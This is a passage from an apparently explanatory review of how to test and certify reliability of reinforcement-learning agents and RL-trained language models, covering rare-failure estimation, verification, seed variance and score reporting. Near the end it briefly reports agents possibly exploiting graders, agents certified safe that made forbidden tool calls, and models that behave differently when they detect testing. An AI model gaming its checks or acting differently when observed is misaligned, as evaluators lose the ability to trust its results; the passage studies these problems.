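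Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against millions of random episodes (20 million for the humanoid), but a team testing a real product would not have that many. The researchers suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The random tests also protect against faults that the predictor misses, because 10,000 random episodes with no failures put an upper bound of 0.03% on the combined rate of all failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator that, unlike ordinary importance sampling, has a guaranteed margin of error for a finite number of samples.

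#### Different conditions in use

The figure of one fall in 110,000 episodes applies to episodes that start from a particular set of standing poses. Uesato and colleagues took these poses from another trained agent's movements and left out every episode in which that agent fell, so that each pose would be recoverable. A humanoid might start from a pose outside this set if someone has just pushed it.

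If only the frequency of each condition changes, the tester can recalculate the failure rate without running new episodes. In the original cart example, if difficult starts make up 1% of use instead of 0.1%, the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If new conditions appear, the tester has to run new episodes. An opponent that adapts to the agent does not follow a fixed distribution, so a record of past games cannot be used to put a limit on future losses.

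In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's failure rate can change with test conditions. They tested agents as a customer would, without seeing inside the network, and ran 10,000 episodes for each condition. An episode counted as a failure if the agent did not complete the task or exceeded a cost budget of 100. On a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, an agent trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise. Adding noise to its actions made almost no difference, but adding noise to both its actions and its observations raised the failure rate to 68%. The test without noise gave a statistically sound upper limit of 3.3% on the failure rate, but that limit does not apply to a robot with noisy sensors.

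On a task where a four-legged robot has to obey a speed limit, the TRPO-Lagrangian agent never exceeded the budget of 100 in 10,000 episodes without noise. GS and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.04% on the probability of exceeding it, slightly above the 0.03% from the 3/n rule. Their bound is higher because they wanted 90% confidence that all nine bounds for different noise levels were correct at once, which requires about 99% confidence in each. The budget was four times the limit used in training, so the result does not show that the agent kept to its training limit.

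A simulator can also differ from the real world in ways nobody has identified. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real-world trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval for average real-world performance.

#### Episodes that are not independent

The n in 3/n counts independent episodes. Suppose a team tests its cart on 30 floor plans, 100 times each, and sees no failure in 3,000 episodes. If the floor plan alone determines whether the cart fails, the team has effectively run 30 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. GS and colleagues avoid this problem by resetting the simulator before every episode and drawing a new starting state and new noise. Independence is harder to achieve with physical robots. *Physical AI* notes that their trials may share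 a setup or an operator, or run back to back.

#### Agents that change

A test result applies only to the network tested. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training, by running 160,000 random episodes for each. Reliability rose and fell as training continued, and the last version was not especially reliable. Falls were so rare that training had little opportunity to correct them. Further training may therefore raise an agent's average return but make it fall more often.

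Rare failures also make it hard to choose among versions. In a shorter random test, 36 of the 50 versions never fell, so the test could not rank them. Importance sampling quickly found falls in the weaker versions and led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable.

A team that tests many versions of an agent and keeps one that never failed can't apply the 3/n rule to that test's results. Suppose the team tests 50 versions, each with a failure probability of exactly 3/n. Each version has a 5% chance of getting through n episodes without a failure, so if the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. The chosen version needs a test on new episodes, as does an agent that developers have retrained to fix a failure.

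### Collisions in a commercial truck planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies guided testing to a commercial system for driving trucks. The system's planner uses a hierarchy of rules and mathematical optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, but the testing problem is the same. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while sensor noise makes the other vehicle appear to be in the wrong place.

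They used two methods to search for noise that causes a collision. Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement learning agent, here with SAC, to add the noise. The agent earns more reward for causing collisions and for adding noise that is likely under an assumed model of the sensors. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, samples new noise from it, and repeats.

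| Method | Simulations | Share with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The percentages for the two guided methods are not failure rates, because both methods search for dangerous noise and Warner and colleagues did not weight the results. Only the random simulations give direct evidence of how often collisions happen, and they put an upper limit of 0.15% on the collision probability under the assumed noise. Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions, but it tends to repeat a single pattern. The collisions found by the diffusion method were more varied and came from more likely noise. Avoiding four of its nine collisions would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

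The noise model came from a safety requirement, not from measurements of a real sensor. Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor that meets the requirement should make the truck at least as safe as it was in the simulations. Any kind of sensor fault that the model leaves out would need a separate test.

Failures can also come from an agent's own random choices, and selecting difficult starting conditions may not help much with these. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the agent's network so that it produces the rare event more often, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. They tested this on more than 300 events, with networks of about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. Some of the events were as rare as one in a billion, and by the 3/n rule, random testing would take three billion episodes to show that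 an event is that rare.

### What formal verification can certify

The 3/n bound never reaches zero, however many episodes a team runs. Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible, but only within a mathematical description of the problem. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks of single decisions from checks of whole trajectories.

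#### Single decisions

To verify a single decision, engineers specify a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings that show an obstacle directly ahead, and a forbidden action, such as driving forward. One type of verifier searches the set for an input that leads to the forbidden action. Another calculates bounds on the network's outputs across the whole set.

The calculated limits are often too wide. Suppose part of a network copies an input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and then subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but a method that tracks the two copies separately gives a range of −1 to 1. If results above 0.6 are forbidden, this range doesn't rule them out. Splitting the inputs into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for each half, which does. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which is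 why exact verification doesn't scale to large networks.

Verification can find faults that random tests miss, as it did in Corsi and colleagues' navigation agents. Each of those agents completed 100 trials without a collision, but by the 3/n rule, its collision rate could still be as high as 3%.

Some newer tools map the whole region of dangerous inputs. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found about 91% of the region in 13 seconds. Even a complete map does not give the probability of failure, which also depends on how often the agent enters the region and what happens afterwards.

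#### Whole trajectories

A policy can pass a check of each decision and still cause an accident through a series of small errors. Ruling this out requires a model of how the environment responds to each action. Uncertainty about the state then builds up with each step, so the calculated limits widen as the episode goes on.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) reduce the amount they have to verify by ensuring that the agent always has a safe way back. They tested this on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to fly a loop without going above three metres.

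1. Engineers prove that a simple controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely within a small set of states around steady flight.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to return the drone to that set quickly without breaking the height limit.
3. A separate policy learns the loop. Before each of its actions takes effect, the system calculates where the backup policy would take the drone, and changes the action as little as possible to keep a safe return available.

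The proof covers every starting state from which the backup policy can return safely in the time allowed. In 10,000 test episodes, 1,000 for each of ten seeds, the drone never broke the limit, although the loop it was meant to follow went half a metre above that limit. Without the correction in the third step, no episode was safe. Adding the correction only after training also kept every episode safe, but the drone then followed the loop 41% to 45% less accurately.

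The correction works for any policy that proposes the actions, so engineers can retrain that policy without losing the guarantee. A failure rate estimated by sampling does not carry over to the retrained policy.

The guarantee requires an exact, deterministic model of the drone, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, camera input and real hardware for future work. In their comparison, an older method they class as provably safe had no violations with the drone but broke the limits in 2.2% of episodes on a lane-keeping task, where the controller could act only at fixed intervals.

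| Method | What it can establish | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random test episodes | With 95% confidence, p is below about 3/n | Independent episodes under the conditions of use |
| Importance sampling | An estimate of p from fewer episodes | The same, plus correct weights and enough tests of every kind of failure |
| Verification of single decisions | No input in a stated set leads to a forbidden action | Whether the set and the rule capture the danger |
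| Proof about whole trajectories | No episode from a stated set of starts breaks the limit | Whether the model matches the real system |

Sampling can also test whether the model used in a proof matches reality, but the 3/n rule still applies. If a team flew the real drone 50 times and it never broke the height limit, the flights alone would show only that it breaks the limit on less than 5.8% of flights.

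## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents discussed so far began training with random weights. A language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on a large body of text, and often after supervised training on worked examples. It can therefore already do part of the task, which changes how it explores, what a run costs and where the uncertainty in its score comes from.

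A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms of the first section, the text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and a complete answer is an episode. For mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

Many recent studies use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a relative of PPO that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *QLPO*, describe. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, eight in their experiments, and each answer gets an advantage

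Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO has no value network and so no learned targets, which removes one of the ways that errors grow in DQN.

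If all eight answers are wrong, the model has nothing to learn from that problem. A model that solves it 30% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 94% of groups, but a model that solves it once in 1,000 attempts will do so in less than 1%. The results of training therefore depend heavily on the starting model. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports on models trained to repair software and use a command line. Reinforcement learning raised average success on three tests from 15.1% to 21.7% when the model had first learned from another model's recorded solutions, but only from 2.7% to 3.6% when the same base model had not.

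Their main run trained a model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and took about 46 hours on 24 graphics processors. A hundred such runs, the number Tanaka and Mahmood used for each control task, would take more than 12 years on one processor. This helps explain why most studies of language models repeat the training three times or not at all.

### Noise in testing a single model

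A language model normally picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same model can solve a problem once and fail the next time. The temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose researchers train several models in identical runs and take each one through a test m times. The variance of the models' average scores is then

σ_run² + σ_test²/m

where σ_run is the standard deviation between training runs and σ_test is the standard deviation between passes of one model through the test. Extra passes reduce only the noise from testing. The main results of *MLToolBench*, for example, come from ten attempts per task by one trained model, with no retraining in between, so those repeats contain no information about σ_run.

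Adding questions to a test reduces σ_test. If a model has the same chance p of solving each of N questions, σ_test is √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.3, that is 8.4 percentage points for 30 questions and 2.0 for 500. σ_test is smaller if the model finds some questions easy and others impossible, because its results on those hardly vary.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this noise when many teams were reporting gains on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. They ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights on three tests, 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a range, because independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their later table of results, the 1.5-billion-weight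 models trained from the same starting model have standard deviations between 3.3 and 7.7 points on AIME'24. Averaging over runs makes the scores much steadier, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

When the same models were tested on five computing clusters, their average AIME'24 scores also differed between clusters, by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of this could be sampling noise. If each average came from ten passes whose scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, five identical clusters would typically show a gap of 4 to 5 points between the highest and lowest averages, and a gap above 7 points about one time in 20. The 6-point gap could therefore be due to chance, but the 8-point gap is hard to explain that way.

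### Reasoning gains that disappeared

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under standard conditions, running each small test ten times and each larger one three times. The models in this table all started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on a larger model's answers, and were then trained further by reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages of questions solved.

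| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. It confirmed DeepScaleR's gains and those from reinforcement learning on base models, which had not yet had supervised training on instructions. One method, Oat-Zero, raised a base model's MATH500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%.

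The retest could rule out gains as large as those reported for Open-RS, but not small ones. With ten passes and a standard deviation of 5 points, an AIME comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 points, but would usually miss a real gain of 2 or 3 points.

Extra passes also do not show whether a gain extends to other questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning overfits, because several models did well on the 2024 competition and less well on the 2025 one. But a drop in score alone is not evidence of overfitting, since the starting model also scored 6.4 points lower on the 2025 questions. The gain over the starting model is more informative. DeepScaleR's gain was about 8 points in both years, whereas LIMR scored 10 points above its own base model on the 2024 questions and about 1 point below it on the 2025 ones.

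These results cover one saved model per published version. They show that the Open-RS models were little better than the model they started from, but they don't show what a second training run would have produced.

More recent results for models of this type are more favorable to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version three times with GRPO. Its average score over five tests rose from 65.4% to 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between training runs. In the run for which they report each test separately, the score rose 6 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but only 0.4 points on AIME'24, so testing on AIME'24 alone would have shown almost no benefit from training.

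### Training the same model again

Several 2026 papers include repeated GRPO runs as a baseline for a new method. The table shows results from *QLPO*, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026). Each row covers three training runs.

| Source | Weights in the model | Test | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 billion | Six mathematics tests | 48.4% | 0.46 points |
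| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7 billion | Six mathematics tests | 58.9% | 0.44 points |
| *QLPO* | 3 billion | Five mathematics and science tests | 43.0% | 0.7 points |
| *QLPO* | 7 billion | Five mathematics and science tests | 68.7% | 0.5 points |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | 7 billion | AIME, one attempt per question | 8.2% | 0.6 points |

Results on other tasks are similar. *WinDOM* (2026) trains a model to find items such as buttons on a computer screen. Three training runs from the same starting network scored within 0.9 points of one another on each of three tests. The model always chose the most likely token during evaluation, so sampling noise did not contribute to the differences. *DAGent* (2026) trains agents to research questions, and the standard deviation across three training seeds was below 1.6 points for both of the paper's own variants.

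If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the central 90% of runs span about 1.6 points. By comparison, TD-MPC, the most consistent of the four control algorithms that Tanaka and Mahmood compared, averaged a span of 12% of the scale. However, much of the language models' consistency comes from their shared starting point. The 7-billion-parameter model in *QLPO* gained only 3.3 points from reinforcement learning, so a 1.6-point span is about half of that gain.

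Three runs also give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is the same in all five rows, pooling them gives a probable range of 0.4 to 1 point. None of the 15 runs collapsed, but by the calculation in the previous section, up to 18% of such runs could still do so. Teams whose baseline runs collapsed would probably also have changed the settings before publishing.

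Two studies mentioned earlier found much more variation. Success ranged from 34% to 49% across Feng and colleagues' 20 runs, and *What Broke & Why* found a standard deviation of about 5 points. Averaging over five or six tests may explain part of the difference, since a run that does badly on one test may do well on another. Nobody has tested that explanation, and none of these studies repeated the training of a leading laboratory's largest model.

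#### Three agents with similar averages

Raoof and colleagues compared three runs of their software agent. Average scores differed by 1.6 points on the main tests and by 2.0 on tests they had not used during development. One run used a different learning rate, and the researchers saved the models at different stages. These differences should, if anything, have widened the spread in scores.

The three agents differed more on individual tests than in their averages. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, they scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%. The model they started from had scored 6.7%, so reinforcement learning seems to have doubled the score in one run and added about 2 points in another. Some of this variation is noise from testing. When the researchers evaluated their main model twice, its scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most tests, and by about 11 points on a test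 with only 50 tasks.

The agreement also depends on when training stops. In the main run, the average reward peaked at about 0.51 and later collapsed to about 0.13, as the agent worked longer and ran out of time in about 80% of its attempts. Raoof and colleagues released a version saved before the collapse. Their comparison therefore shows that selected stages of training are repeatable, but not how often a complete run collapses.

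#### Pairing runs by seed

When Bjorck and colleagues gave pairs of robot-control runs the same start, the final scores in each pair were almost uncorrelated. Pairing runs seems to work better in *The Illusion of Diversity*, which trained GRPO and a new method, VEPO, with the same three seeds. On the smaller model, VEPO scored 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points higher than GRPO. These differences have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, compared with the 0.8 expected if the runs were unrelated. Three pairs are too few to measure the correlation well, but the result suggests that seeds that improve one method's score can also improve a similar method's score.

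The pairs in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* are less consistent. With 256 attempts per question, the new method, Cue-GRPO, solved more AIME questions at least once with every seed, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. With one attempt per question, it led by 1.0 point with one seed and trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other two. The paper's main experiment used the seed with the largest lead on both measures. This may not have been deliberate, but a reader who saw only that experiment would have thought that the method also improved first attempts.

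#### Stable accuracy, variable length

In the repeated GRPO runs of Chen and colleagues, answer length varied much more between runs than accuracy did. The 7-billion-weight model's answers averaged 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation between runs of 1,076 tokens, or 12% of the mean, compared with 0.7% for accuracy. For the 3-billion-weight model, the figures were 12% for length and 1.6% for accuracy. The reward counted only correct answers, so these results fit the earlier finding that runs differ most in the behaviour that training specifies least.

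Longer answers cost more to generate, and this much variation in length affects comparisons. When Chen and colleagues doubled the group size, GRPO's answers became 11% longer for one model and 19% longer for another, but differences of that size could easily come from the seed. Their own method, QLPO, halved the length of the smaller model's answers, a change far larger than the variation between runs.

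### A seed effect larger than every treatment

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing datasets and training recipes. They then retrained one configuration with two new seeds. The original and new runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions.

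All three runs were supervised training on written examples, and the researchers used reinforcement learning only at a later stage, so the runs do not show how much reinforcement learning varies. The result still matters for studies of reinforcement learning because the supervised stage often comes first. If every reinforcement learning run starts from the same saved model, the measured spread leaves out any variation from the supervised stage. Repeating the whole process for each run would include variation from both stages.

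Most of the drop in the weak run came from logic questions, where the score fell from about 55 to 36. In the same run, the model failed to give 41% of its answers in the requested form, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These figures are rough because, with only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

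They recommend measuring behaviour as well as accuracy, because all three models reasoned in Greek and wrote traces of similar length, between 132 and 152 words. The reasoning language was stable, but the case for length is weaker because its standard deviation was about 7% of the mean, slightly more than the 6% for accuracy.

### Agents that use tools

A language-model agent works through software, often called a scaffold, that passes its commands to tools and returns the results. An early difference in wording can lead the agent to open a different file, see different information and try a different repair. Small differences grow similarly during DQN training, but the language model's weights stay fixed while the agent works.

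Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs, using three models and two scaffolds on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each of 12 configurations through the full set ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

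Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the most likely token, did not remove the noise. One model's ten scores at that setting still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token ranks as most likely. A temperature of zero can also make the agent perform worse. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model trained by reinforcement learning, solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero with the same scaffold.

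If the standard deviation between passes is 1.5 points, each agent needs nine passes under the sample-size formula for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Many published improvements are about that size and come from a single pass.

The choice of scaffold had a much larger effect. With R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE-preview was trained on, that model solved 34.4% of the problems and another model, Devstral-2, solved 34.9%. With a simpler scaffold, nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% and Devstral-2 solved 63.5%. A reader who saw only the R2E-Gym results would think the two models equally good, so a score measures the model and scaffold together.

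#### Once in five attempts, or all five

Someone who relies on an agent also needs to know whether it will succeed every time. Researchers use two measures for k attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

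An agent that succeeds on each independent attempt with probability 0.8 has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5).

Pass@k is the relevant measure when someone can easily check the results and keep a good one, as a programmer can with a reliable set of tests. It is misleading for an agent that sends messages or makes payments, because a later success does not undo an earlier mistake.

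The formulas apply to a single task and give wrong answers if p is an average over many different tasks. The table compares results from Bjarnason and colleagues with what the formulas would give if every problem were equally difficult. DeepSWE-preview used R2E-Gym, and Devstral-2 used nano-agent.

| | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
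| The same average, all problems equally difficult | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, measured | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| The same average, all problems equally difficult | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Both agents solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never, which makes them more consistent than their average scores suggest. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks has a pass^5 (the share of tasks solved in all five attempts) of 80%, and its owner can learn which tasks to give it. If it instead has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, its pass^5 is 33%, and choosing its tasks doesn't make it more reliable. Even so, DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 was less than half its average score.

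#### Other measures of reliability

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal by Rabanser and colleagues to divide an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Rabanser and colleagues also found that more capable agents were not automatically more reliable.

Wiedmann and colleagues studied how the user's choices affect an agent's consistency. Their agents had to find and operate specialised scientific models, for example to predict how RNA molecules fold. The researchers varied the instructions, the time limit, the language model and two other settings, and repeated every combination five times. In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished in some attempts and not in others. Asking the agent to verify its answer had little effect on whether it did so, but giving it a verification tool changed its behaviour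 substantially.

Averaging only finished attempts can hide this kind of failure. On the RNA task, agents finished 62% of attempts, and in those they closed an average of 85% of the gap between the language model's own score and the specialised model's. Counting unfinished attempts as no improvement lowers the average to 53%.

### Keeping a record of failed attempts

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) uses the term "reporting rule" for the procedure that turns records of attempts into a score. One example is how evaluators treat failed attempts. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed, 20 fail and 20 end in a software crash. Its success rate is 60% if crashes count as failures and 75% if evaluators leave them out.

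Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped attempts next to the main score, and most dropped some failures without showing a count. When the researchers changed only the reporting rule for existing outputs, scores moved by as much as 20.9 points. This largest change was on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning work, where the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of a pass and 13.3% under another. On a different test, changing the grader reversed the order of two well-known models.

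Such rules can also affect training. If the program that calculates the reward crashes, one of the training libraries examined gives the answer a reward of zero, while another marks the reward as missing. Under GRPO, if the program crashes on one answer in a group of eight correct answers, a reward of zero gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, so training pushes the model away from a correct answer.

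Masters and colleagues propose publishing a rollout card with every score. The card contains:

- the task, the agent's messages and tool calls, and what the environment returned
- the timing and final status of every attempt, including crashes and cancellations
- the rule that produced the score, with its version
- a list of what the rule ignored and what the publishers withheld, for example for privacy

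With such a record, another team can apply its own rule without running new attempts and ask questions that the original researchers did not. Using partial records from GAP, a study of tool safety, Masters and colleagues found that 20.6% of the agent responses certified as safe had made forbidden tool calls. However, a card does not compensate for a small sample, and a complete record of one training run describes only that run.

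### Whether a higher score means the intended behaviour

Reinforcement learning can raise a test score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it to reduce how often their Greek model left out the requested answer line, from 24% of cases to 2.5%. A control model that received random rewards did not improve, so the reward caused the change. The fix was useful, but if a test checks only the answer line, the higher score could be mistaken for better reasoning.

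Raoof and colleagues looked for signs that their agent had learned to exploit its grader. After reinforcement learning, it made 31% more tool calls per attempt and corrected itself more often. On 100 software problems it had not trained on, it solved 18 it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. They conclude that it had learned to explore more thoroughly. The results on these new problems are good evidence against a trick that works only on the training tasks, but weaker evidence against a general habit of satisfying automated tests, because such tests decided success in both training and evaluation.

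A language model that detects signs that it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in use, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.
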